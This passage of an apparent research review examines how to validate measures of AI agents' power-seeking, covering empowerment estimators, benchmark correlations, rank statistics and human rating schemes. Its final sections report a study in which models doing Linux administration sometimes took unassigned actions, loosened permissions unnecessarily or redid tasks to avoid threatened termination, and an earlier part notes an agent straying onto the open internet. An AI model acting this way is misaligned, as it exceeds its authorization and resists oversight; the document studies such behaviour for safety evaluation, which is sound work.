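because the probabilities $P(s \mid a)$ add up to 1 and the $P(s)$ to at most 1. The scores of single futures can still be negative, as on the page with unreliable exits, but their average for an action cannot.

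The average of −0.094 bits for invalid typing is therefore too low by at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the score for valid typing. Song and colleagues attribute negative values to limited data and imperfect approximation. If the error were the same for valid and invalid entries, the gap between them would still be correct. But EELMA's leftover errors can depend on the action, so part of the gap could be error.

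Theory doesn't guarantee that a valid password should score higher than an invalid one. Suppose the agent types a valid password half the time, and each attempt leads permanently to either the control panel or an error page. Both kinds of attempt then carry exactly 1 bit. If the agent types a valid password 90% of the time, a valid attempt carries 0.15 bits and an invalid one carries 3.32 bits, because the rarer outcome gives more information about what comes next.

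The order of the two scores changes if the agent can try again. Suppose its first password is right half the time, and it logs in after half of its failed first attempts. A valid first attempt then carries 0.42 bits and an invalid one 0.21. The experiment shows that EELMA's scores respond to whether a password works, but there is no known right answer to check them against.

A cleaner experiment would assign access at random. Half the runs would start with the administrator's account and half without it, and the researcher would compare the proxy's scores for the starting states rather than for typing the password. A third group could log in to an account that gives no new access. If the proxy scored that account as highly as the administrator's, it would be responding to the login screen or the word "password". A view-only account should score between these two accounts, as long as the administrator's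 account can do everything the view-only account can.

### Task reward on two benchmarks

Most benchmarks for agents already record success, so task reward is a convenient outside criterion. Song and colleagues used task reward on two benchmarks to test their hypothesis that effective empowerment tracks general capability.

WebArena contains working copies of several kinds of website, which researchers run on their own machines. An agent might have to find the price range of a printer or change a setting. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), automatic rules check the agent's answer, the address it reached or the content of the page, and a language model judges some answers by their meaning. Song and colleagues tested four models on four of the sites. They added goals written by a language model to give EELMA more data, but did not count those goals in the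 reward.

The table shows the results for the three OpenAI models. Discounted reward is higher for agents that succeed in fewer steps. The empowerment figures are averages over three training runs of EELMA.

| Site | Model | Success rate | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.417 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.508 |
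| GitLab | o3 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.383 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.421 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.710 |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.387 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.356 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.455 |
| Shopping Admin | o3 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.362 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.496 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.688 |
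| Shopping | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.553 |

Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between reward and empowerment on every site except Shopping, where they found no clear relationship. But with four models and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be a multiple of 0.2, so these figures must come from a different calculation or from more data points. In the table, the two measures give the same full order only for Shopping Admin. On GitLab and Reddit, both rank GPT-4o first but rank the other two differently.

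The agreement also depends on discounting. By success rate, o3 beats GPT-4o on Reddit and Shopping Admin, although it takes longer. If we use success rate as the criterion, the rank correlation for these three models is 0.5 on GitLab and Shopping Admin, −0.5 on Reddit and −1 on Shopping. These results give little support to the hypothesis if what matters is whether an agent can do something, however slowly.

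In the other benchmark, τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change airline bookings or shop orders. The benchmark then compares the final database with a target. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline domain, estimated empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. In the retail domain, the relationship was reversed.

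### Where empowerment and reward disagreed

Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be the bottleneck on the Shopping site. An agent can reach any product page and still misjudge a price range, so more influence over the site wouldn't help it. If so, failed runs should often reach the right page and then give the wrong answer, which one could check in the records. A simpler explanation is that reward hardly varies between the models, so nothing can correlate with it strongly. The three models in the table succeeded on 24, 28 and 29 of 187 tasks, and chance could account for differences that small.

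On the test version of Reddit, the Qwen model performed poorly but had about as much estimated empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues attribute this to its detours to outside addresses, which it made in 43 of its 106 runs. More than half of these visits went to the real Reddit, 18% to its help site and 21% to blank pages. The detours didn't help with the task, but an agent that leaves its test environment for the open internet is concerning to someone monitoring power, so a high score is not obviously a mistake.

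In τ-bench retail, the smaller models often called tools that didn't exist or used them wrongly, and different mistakes produced different error messages. An agent that makes eight such mistakes equally often, each with its own message, has 3 bits of influence over what it reads next and none over the shop's database. Song and colleagues conclude that empowerment becomes uninformative when every model is close to the lowest possible performance, as in retail, where pass rates were 3–7%.

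But the airline results may have the same problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks. The Qwen models passed 28–34% of the airline tasks, fewer than an agent that does nothing would pass. If each model attempted the 50 tasks once, only three tasks separated the best from the worst. Three models would also fall into any given order by chance one time in six, so neither the agreement in one domain nor the reversal in the other is strong evidence.

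### Whether reward is the right criterion

Errors in the benchmark limit how well any proxy can agree with it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises τ-bench's comparison of databases because it requires no subjective judgment. This makes the reward consistent, but it can still be consistently wrong. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in the related benchmark τ²-bench where the verifier scores a correct run the same as doing nothing.

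WebArena's scores are wrong in both directions. Zhu and colleagues found that it overstates performance by 1.4–5.2%, partly because it accepts some empty answers and answers padded with irrelevant information. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 tasks that three newer agents had all failed and found faulty annotations or scoring in 134 of them, about a fifth of the 684 tasks it considered.

Reviewing the runs can correct some of these errors. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has people re-examine every failed run and count it as a success only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses language models to classify failed airline runs as the fault of the agent or of the benchmark. Both procedures correct only wrongly recorded failures, so a run that passes because the agent did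 nothing still counts as a success.

Task success is an imperfect criterion for power, even when it is recorded perfectly. An agent that has to change one price might log in as administrator and then edit the wrong product. It receives no reward, but it has gained control of the whole shop. Another agent might find the answer to its question on the first page and receive full reward without gaining any power. A low correlation with reward therefore doesn't show that a measure of power is wrong, and a high correlation may only show that the measure tracks skill.

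Other outside criteria are more closely related to control. Ji and colleagues measured how close their agents came to a ball, a set of cubes or the centre of an arena, where they expected the agents to have more influence. In Crafter they counted achievements, such as making a tool, and their agents completed 7 or 8 of 22. Achievements and estimated empowerment rose together during training, but anything else that improves with training would have risen too.

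Reward is a better criterion if the researcher compares situations instead of agents. One could save the shop website just before and just after a login, start the same agent from each point with the same 100 varied goals, and count its successes. Using one agent keeps skill constant, and success across many goals is close to the definition of power. If the agent attained 20 goals from the point before the login and 50 from the point after it, the difference of 30 percentage points would be almost five times its standard error. The result would still depend on the list of goals, because an administrator's account would help little with customers' errands.

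## Agreement in ranking between estimators

Many uses of a power proxy depend only on the order of its scores. If a safety team has time to read only the 20 highest-scoring of 1,000 recorded runs, it will pick the same 20 whether the scores are correct or all double what they should be.

But rank agreement can be high even when a proxy is useless to the team. Suppose the proxy gives its lowest scores to the 20 runs in which the agent gained the most power, and puts the other 980 in the right order. The team would read none of those 20 runs, yet Spearman's correlation between the proxy and power would be 0.88, because the correlation gives all 1,000 positions equal weight. For this team, a better measure of agreement is the share of the 20 most powerful runs that appear in the proxy's top 20, which here is zero.

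### States, actions, agents and environments

A proxy can rank states, actions, agents or whole environments, and it can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose an estimator adds 0.6 bits to every score of an agent that writes long messages:

| Agent | Score | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | True | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Terse | Estimated | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
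| Wordy | True | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wordy | Estimated | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

For each agent, the estimator ranks the three pages correctly, so the correlation is 1. On every page, it ranks the two agents in the wrong order, so the correlation is −1. Across all six scores, the correlation is 0.49.

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text face the same choice. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for two of the options. Applied to agents and pages, with $X_i$ and $Y_i$ for the two measures' scores of all agents on page $i$, they are

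$$r_{\text{page by page}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{averages}} = \rho(\bar X, \bar Y)$$

One way to measure how well two estimators agree in ranking is to rank the agents on each page, correlate the two estimators' rankings, and average the correlations over pages. Another way is to average each agent's scores over pages first and then rank the agents once. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), a yearly competition for measures of translation quality long used the page-by-page method, with sentences in place of pages. In 2021 it switched to putting all translations in one list, so its results before and after the change measure different things.

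The ranking of actions can be wrong even if the ranking of states is right. The agent that presses its favourite of four exits 97% of the time has an effective empowerment of 0.24 bits, which is correct for the page. But each press of the favourite button contributes 0.04 bits, while each press of another button contributes 6.64 bits because the agent rarely presses it. These values rank the other buttons above the favourite, even though no button leaves the agent with more power than another.

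Two measures can also agree in how they rank moments during training but disagree in how they rank training methods. In the Crafter experiments of Ji and colleagues, estimated empowerment rose along with achievements during training, but the method with the highest estimate reached 7 or 8 achievements, while a variant without one correction term reached more than 9. The comparison is imperfect, because without that term the variant's scores no longer estimate a lower bound on empowerment.

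### Rank agreement on the five pages

The five versions of the shop's control page show how single pairs and ties affect Spearman's correlation. Tied pages share the average of the positions they occupy, and 1 is the lowest rank:

| Page | Average optimal value | Empowerment | Outcome entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Random exits | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Two exits | 3 | 4 | 2 |
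| Unreliable exits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Four exits | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **ρ with average optimal value** | 1 | 0.895 | 0.516 |

Because of the ties, one has to compute the ordinary correlation of the ranks. The shortcut formula based on squared rank differences would give 0.9 for empowerment and 0.575 for outcome entropy.

Empowerment's correlation is 0.105 short of perfect agreement because it ranks the page with two exits above the page with unreliable exits. Almost all of outcome entropy's shortfall comes from the page with random exits, which it ties with the most powerful page even though the agent controls nothing there. Ranking that page correctly would raise outcome entropy's correlation to 0.973. The remaining shortfall comes from its tie between the page with four exits and the page with unreliable exits.

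Goal-attainment power agrees perfectly at $\zeta = 1$. At $\zeta = 2$ its correlation is 0.872, slightly below empowerment's. It makes the same swap as empowerment and also ranks random exits below one exit, although the two tie under average optimal value.

Trained networks almost never produce exact ties. A network that estimated average optimal value very accurately might score the two powerless pages at 0.499 and 0.501, and its correlation would be 0.975 instead of 1. One alternative is to count the pairs of pages on which two measures agree, where a tie counts as agreement only if both measures have it. Empowerment then gets 9 of the 10 pairs right and outcome entropy gets 5. Kendall's τ, another common measure, also compares pairs, but *Ties Matter* points out that its variants handle ties differently and that the translation competition did not always use the same one. A researcher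 should therefore report which variant they used along with the value of τ.

Pages that are easy to rank raise the correlation here too. Empowerment ranks the two powerless pages correctly, and without them its correlation with average optimal value falls from 0.895 to 0.5. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes the same effect for ROUGE-1, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. Among systems with very similar scores, ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgments is near zero. A proxy validated on a mixture of dead ends and control panels may therefore be unable to distinguish between two control panels.

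### How noise limits agreement

Two perfectly valid measures can disagree because of noise. Average optimal value is 0.680 for unreliable exits and 0.667 for two exits, and a researcher who estimates both by sampling reward functions may get them in the wrong order. The value from a single reward function has a variance of 0.0209 for unreliable exits and 0.0556 for two exits. For the true gap of 0.0133 to equal two standard errors, the number of independent samples per state has to be

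$$N = \frac{4\,(0.0209 + 0.0556)}{0.01333^2} \approx 1{,}700$$

With this many samples, the estimates come out in the wrong order about 2% of the time, compared with 31% for 100 samples. When the order is wrong, the noisy reference ranks two exits first, as empowerment does, so empowerment appears to agree better than it really does.

Using the same reward functions for both states reduces the noise. The variance of a difference is

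$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Both pages can lead to A and B, so a reward function that values A highly raises both scores, and much of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The covariance of 0.0217 lowers the variance of the difference from 0.0765 to 0.0332 and the required number of samples to about 750. Using the same reward functions for both pages also saves computation, because value iteration, the method Harris used, computes the value of every state for each reward function.

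The saving depends on the overlap between the two states. If each exit led to outcomes that the other page could not reach, the covariance would be zero and sharing would not improve precision. If the rewards are independent, sharing cannot reduce precision either, because raising a reward never lowers an optimal value and so the covariance cannot be negative. Other comparisons lack this guarantee. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proves that the benefit of testing two systems on the same inputs depends on how their scores vary together. On the paper's translation data, using the same inputs was generally better.

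Noise also limits how strongly two estimators can correlate. If their errors are independent, the observed correlation is roughly the correlation without noise multiplied by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each estimator's correlation with a repetition of itself. For example, if a network's scores correlate at 0.8 between training runs and the reference values correlate at 0.9 between samples, even a perfectly valid proxy would reach only about 0.85. EELMA's state-by-state correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted reference could be near such a limit, but one would have to repeat both measurements to find out.

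### EELMA compared with simpler measures

An agent's runs also yield much simpler statistics than EELMA's estimate, such as how evenly the agent spreads its visits over different states (visitation entropy). Song and colleagues tested whether EELMA predicts discounted reward better than these do. They pooled all combinations of model and domain, which gave 16 points for WebArena and 6 for τ-bench, and calculated Spearman's correlation with reward:

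| Measure | τ-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA's estimate | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Unique-state ratio | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Trajectory length | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

EELMA has the highest positive correlation on both benchmarks. A strong negative correlation could be just as useful for prediction if its sign were known in advance, but the correlations for visitation entropy and the unique-state ratio change sign between the benchmarks. Trajectory length has a negative correlation on both, partly because discounting lowers the reward for slow successes.

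There are too few points to establish these differences. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for EELMA's correlation of 0.39 is about −0.15 to 0.75, which includes visitation entropy's 0.16. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 points as independent even though the same four models appear on all four sites. On τ-bench, a random order of six points would give a correlation of 0.71 or more about 7% of the time, and Song and colleagues call those values descriptive. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites work on automatic summaries that also found wide confidence intervals for correlations between metrics and human judgments.

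Pooling makes the τ-bench figure especially hard to interpret. The models passed far more of the airline tasks than of the retail tasks. If all three airline points also had higher estimated empowerment than all three retail points, the pooled correlation would be 0.54 even with empowerment ranking the models in exactly the wrong order within both domains. A high pooled correlation can therefore come from the difference between the domains, without any agreement about the models.

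### The correlations within each website

The pooled WebArena figure of 0.39 is much lower than the 0.83 to 0.94 that Song and colleagues report within GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, a range that Spearman's correlation cannot produce from four untied averages. One can recompute the correlations for the three OpenAI models, whose scores are in the paper's tables:

| Site | Spearman | Pearson |
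|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Reddit | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Shopping Admin | 1 | 0.83 |
| Shopping | −0.5 | −0.11 |

The Pearson column gives the ordinary correlation, computed from the scores instead of their ranks. Its values for the first three sites span exactly the reported range, and its value for Shopping is close to zero, which fits the flat relationship that Song and colleagues describe. The reported figures are therefore probably Pearson correlations for three models, although the paper uses the same symbol for its Spearman correlations.

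Pearson's correlation is a reasonable choice in itself. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) repeatedly split sets of human and automatic scores in half and checked whether both halves ranked the automatic metrics in the same order. Pearson's correlation gave more consistent rankings than Spearman's or Kendall's. But with only three points, one exceptional model can determine the correlation. On GitLab and Reddit, GPT-4o's lead on both measures is enough to produce a high correlation, even though the measures rank the other two models differently. If the scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three pairs would give a correlation of at least 0.94, positive or negative, about 22% of the time, and at least 0.83 about 37% of the time.

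The rank correlations are no more reliable, because many of the differences between models are tiny. On Shopping Admin, estimated empowerment averaged over three training runs is 0.362 bits for o3 and 0.356 for GPT-4o-mini. The estimate is higher for o3 in the first run and for GPT-4o-mini in the other two. Without the first run, the correlation would be 0.5 instead of 1. On GitLab, o3 succeeded 22 times and GPT-4o-mini 20, so o3 has a slightly higher reward. If GPT-4o-mini had the higher reward, the correlation there would be 1 instead of 0.5.

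The same twelve scores also show how much depends on what one ranks:

| What the two measures rank | ρ |
|---|---|
| Models on each site, averaged over the four sites | 0.38 |
| Models, by their average over all sites | 0.50 |
| Sites for each model, averaged over the three models | −0.33 |
| Sites, by their average over all models | 0.20 |
| All twelve combinations of model and site | 0.43 |

The contrast between 0.39 and the range of 0.83 to 0.94 comes from using a different coefficient and leaving out Shopping. The first and last rows show that pooling does not explain it, because with rank correlations and all four sites, the average within sites is about as low as the pooled figure.

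Empowerment and reward agree poorly when used to rank sites. Shopping Admin has the lowest average empowerment but the second-highest reward. There is little reason to expect better agreement, because a site can have easy tasks without giving an agent much influence. A researcher comparing agents should therefore test them on the same site.

### Agreement through shared errors

Two estimators can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose each one's score is the sum of true power, an error that both share and an error of its own, and that these three are independent with variances $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. The correlation between the estimators, and the correlation of each with power, are

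$$\frac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_P}{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

With variances of 1, 3 and 0.25, the estimators correlate at 0.94 with each other but at only 0.49 with power. Lowering $\sigma_E^2$ makes each estimator more precise, which brings their correlation with each other closer to 1 but barely changes their correlation with power.

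Shared recordings are one source of such errors. The error bars in Song and colleagues' WebArena results come from three training runs of EELMA on the same recorded behaviour. They show how much the scores vary with the random start of training, but not how much they would vary with new recordings. If an unusual series of page errors made an agent look influential, all three training runs would probably produce the same error.

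A shared encoder causes a different problem. It might turn a view-only control panel and an editable one into almost the same list of numbers, because their text differs by a single word. Two networks that receive only those numbers can't distinguish the panels, even if their designs are quite different. Training the second network on new runs wouldn't help, but giving it a different encoder might.

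Estimators can also share a definition of the state. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues compared their method with two older ones and gave all three the same variables, which in one test were only the coordinates of a ball. If a researcher also wanted to measure an agent's control over its own body, all three methods would miss it, and their agreement would not reveal the omission.

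Estimators that work in different ways are less likely to make the same mistakes. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder, an older method, infers actions from their results, while LatentGCE learns to predict results from actions. Ji and colleagues ran both on a pendulum, where empowerment is known to be highest in the upright position. LatentGCE found this position and the decoder method didn't. They trained each method only once, so another run of the decoder method might have succeeded. Without the known answer, the disagreement would have shown that at least one method was wrong, but not which one.

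Two accurate estimators can also disagree, for instance because they use different time horizons. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in a grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow opening. With a discount factor of 0.5, empowerment was high both at the opening and in the middle of each room. With a factor of 0.95, which gives more weight to later steps, it was concentrated at the opening. Estimators with these two settings would rank the squares differently, so a researcher should match the horizons before looking for an error.

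The retail tasks in τ-bench can be used to expose an error that two estimators share. Any two accurate estimators that use the text an agent reads will count the varied error messages from failed calls as influence. If one of them used the shop's database instead, the two would disagree, because it would find no influence in the failed calls, which leave the database unchanged.

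## What people judge when they rate power

Human ratings can expose errors that estimators share, because people who read a transcript of the agent's run don't depend on the estimators' encoder or training. But this works only if researchers know which question the raters answered, and raters could interpret "How much power did the agent gain?" in several ways.

### Five questions about one login

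Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to change the price of one product and gives it the administrator's password for the job. The agent logs in, changes the price and logs out.

| Question | Answer for this login | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| How many options did the agent gain? | Many, since it could edit any price, read customer records and close accounts | What the account can do |
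| How much control did it gain over other people? | Some over customers, little over the owner | Who depends on the shop, and who can withdraw the agent's access |
| Did it take more than the task needed? | No, if only administrators can change prices | Whether a lesser account would have been enough |
| Did it have authorization? | Yes | What the owner said |
| Did it mean to gain power? | Apparently not | Why the agent logged in |

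On a scale from 1 to 7, a rater who thinks about options might give the login a 6, while one who thinks about authorization might give it a 1. Their average of 3.5 would not be a measure of either options or authorization.

The answers also change independently. If the agent had stolen the password, it would have gained the same options without authorization. If the shop also had an account that could edit only prices, the login would have been authorized but excessive. If the agent had followed the wrong link into the control panel, it would have gained options without meaning to.

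The question about other people is closest to how social scientists use the word "power". *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) cites the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability of carrying out one's will within a social relationship, even against resistance. An agent alone on a disconnected computer might have thousands of options but no power in this sense. Average optimal value and empowerment concern an agent's options, so ratings of authorization or intent are a poor test of either measure.

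### How annotation schemes define the question

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a collection of 134 text-based games, measures power by its effects. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used its labels to steer game-playing agents away from unwanted behaviour. For each scene, raters judged the physical and economic impact of the player's actions, and how much direct influence the player had over how many other characters. A fourth score covers well-being. An agent's power is the sum of the four scores over all scenes, averaged over $k$ playthroughs:

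$$\text{Power} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(E_{\text{physical}} + E_{\text{economic}} + E_{\text{social}} + E_{\text{well-being}}\big)_i$$

This leaves out power that an agent holds but doesn't use. The administrator login would score almost nothing, since the agent changed only one price. Longer playthroughs can also accumulate higher totals, and adding the four scores requires deciding how much physical impact equals a given amount of money.

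The scores may also track harm. Mujtaba and colleagues found strong positive correlations between power and violations such as killing and stealing when they steered agents towards or away from each of them. This may be because the games offer power mostly through violence, but the same pattern would appear if raters tended to see more power in harmful acts.

Atif and colleagues instead asked about relationships between people. Raters watched scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films and judged whether each speaker had more power than each of the others, less, or the same amount. They also marked the kinds of power each character used, such as coercion, legitimate authority, expertise or charisma. In one case, two raters agreed that an abusive father had power over his family, but one saw his behaviour as legitimate paternal authority and the other saw it as coercion.

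In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked about need and authorization without mentioning power. Their raters examined single steps by agents that operate a computer. A step counts as misaligned if it follows malicious instructions on the screen, causes harm the user didn't want or has nothing to do with the task. The researchers told raters to prefer "aligned" whenever a step could plausibly support the user's goal.

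The administrator login would therefore count as aligned, and probably still would if an account for editing prices had been available. Opening an unrelated application would count as misaligned even if it gave the agent no new abilities. An accurate proxy for power could conflict with these labels in both cases.

Context can change the answer under any scheme. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied moral labels that earlier annotators had attached to actions in the source code of text games. Those annotators had ignored what happened earlier in the game, so breaking into a house always counted as bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed new raters 210 of these actions, each with the 15 turns before it. The new raters agreed with the old labels 67% of the time on whether the action was good or bad, but only 24% of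 the time on the full label, which included who was affected and how severely. Similarly, a label attached to the login command alone could not reflect the owner's permission.

### What the agreement figures correct for

The studies report agreement between raters with different statistics:

| Study | What raters judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atif and colleagues | Which of two speakers has more power | 2 | Gwet's AC2: 0.57 (French), 0.44 (Arabic) |
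| Atif and colleagues | Which kinds of power a character uses | 2 | Jaccard similarity: 0.59 (both languages) |
| Ning and colleagues | Whether a step is aligned, or how it is misaligned | 3 | Fleiss' kappa: 0.84 |
| Ammanabrolu and colleagues | Whether an action is good or bad | 5 | Krippendorff's alpha: 0.30 (raw agreement: 83%) |

Jaccard similarity suits questions where raters can choose more than one answer. It is the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one rater marks coercion and authority and the other marks only authority, the similarity is 0.5. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

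The other three statistics do, by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that one would expect from chance:

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

They differ in how they estimate $P_e$. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Both assume that guessing raters would use each label as often as it occurs in the data. If $p_j$ is the share of ratings with label $j$, then $P_e$ is approximately $\sum_j p_j^2$, which is high when one label dominates. An alpha of 0.30 with 83% raw agreement implies a $P_e$ of about 76%. With two labels, this means one label made up about 86% of the ratings.

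Gwet's statistic is based on the assumption that when one label dominates, most cases are easy and raters rarely have to guess. With $K$ labels, its estimate of $P_e$ is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)/(K-1)$. For the ratings that Ammanabrolu and colleagues collected, this estimate is only 24%, so the statistic would be 0.78 instead of 0.30. AC2, the version that Atif and colleagues use, can also count near misses, such as "more power" against "equal power", as partial agreement.

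The 0.57 for power in French films can therefore be compared with other figures from the same film study, but not with Ning and colleagues' 0.84. The same raters reached 0.98 for the characters' gender in French and 1.00 in Arabic, so general carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement about power. Atif and colleagues suggest that people may really perceive power differently, but they acknowledge that two raters per scene cannot capture the range of plausible views.

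Ning and colleagues' kappa implies that two raters chose the same label about 90% of the time. Their guidelines, which include a checklist and a default answer for doubtful cases, helped. The choice of material probably helped too. They kept runs with attacks only if the attack had succeeded, inserted harmful steps into some ordinary runs, and had one annotator remove uninformative steps beforehand. Agreement might be lower on runs where an agent takes slightly more access than it needs.

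Leaving out contested cases has a similar effect. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the MACHIAVELLI labels and discarded items without a consensus among the crowdworkers. Their classifier for physical power was right 89% of the time, but its other scores imply that only about 11% of the scenes it flagged carried the human label. Since only about 1.5% of scenes had that label, a classifier that never flagged anything would have been right about 98.5% of the time. Raw accuracy is nearly meaningless for behaviour this rare, and power-seeking by current agents may be as rare.

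### SysAdmin's ratings of power-seeking

SysAdmin counts behavior as power-seeking only if it goes beyond the task. In each run, Azarm and colleagues gave a language model ten Linux administration tasks one after another in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. They chose tasks that a model can complete harmlessly but that make extra access or persistence seem useful.

They tested seven models under four conditions. The instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither. Ten runs per model and condition gave $7 \times 4 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}800$ tasks.

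The judge, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the instructions, the commands and the tested model's written reasoning, and looked for self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, unauthorized changes to the environment and concealment. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Broadly, the models in these tasks had started unassigned work, loosened permissions unnecessarily or returned to earlier tasks to avoid termination.

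The threat alone did not produce more flags. There were 7 with the threat alone, 14 with neither addition and 15 in each of the other two conditions. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 14 would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

#### Correcting the judge's errors

Two graduate researchers in AI safety reviewed all 51 flagged tasks and a random sample of 51 unflagged ones. They confirmed 40 of the flags, rejected 11 and found no missed cases in the sample. They then reviewed an unreported number of additional unflagged tasks and again found none. Azarm and colleagues therefore assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were benign. They don't report how often the two reviewers agreed, so the 11 rejections may include disputed cases.

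To correct the rate, let $\theta$ be the true share of power-seeking tasks, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of power-seeking tasks it flags) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of benign tasks it leaves unflagged). Flags come from both true cases and false alarms, so the expected share of flagged tasks is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

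Under Azarm and colleagues' assumption, the judge found all 40 true cases, so $q_1 = 1$. It left 2,749 of 2,760 benign tasks unflagged, so $q_0 = 0.996$. The corrected rate is then

$$\theta = \frac{0.0182 + 0.9960 - 1}{0.9960} \approx 1.43\%$$

This is just 40 divided by 2,800. People had reviewed every flag, so the formula adds nothing to the count of confirmed cases.

Applying the formula to the 102 sampled tasks alone would give nonsense. The judge left 51 of the 62 benign tasks in that sample unflagged, a specificity of only 82%, and the corrected rate would be −19%. The sample makes false alarms look far too common because half of it consists of flagged tasks, compared with 2% of all tasks. Any sound estimate therefore has to give the unflagged tasks their true weight, which makes the result very sensitive to missed cases:

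| Unflagged tasks that were power-seeking | Missed cases | Judge's sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1.43% |
| 1% | 27 | about 60% | about 2.4% |
| 5.7% | 157 | about 20% | about 7.0% |

The review of 51 unflagged tasks cannot rule out the second row. If the judge had missed 1% of unflagged tasks, a random sample of 51 would still contain no misses 60% of the time. The last row shows the highest miss rate consistent with the sample at the usual 95% level. Ruling out a 1% miss rate at that level would require reviewing 299 tasks and finding no misses.

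Azarm and colleagues also tested whether the judge could detect obvious cases by explicitly instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power. The judge flagged all 40 runs, but it had access to the instructions, so it could have recognized these runs without noticing anything in the model's behaviour. The 100% detection rate also seems to count whole runs. The difference is much smaller in the paper's table of average scores, where overall power-seeking is 0.093 for this test and 0.06 for the same model without the instructions.

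In the film study, when language models disagreed with the human raters about kinds of power, they most often chose legitimate authority where the raters chose coercion. A judge with the same tendency would miss some power-seeking by treating it as normal administration.

#### Differences between models

The paper's scores imply the following numbers of flags for each model:

| Model | Flags in 400 tasks | Corrected rate |
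|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0% |

The correction subtracts roughly the same amount from every model that had any flags, as if the judge raised false alarms equally often for all of them. If all 11 rejected flags belonged to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate would be 3.25%, and the other models' rates would need no correction. Counting each model's confirmed cases would avoid this assumption.

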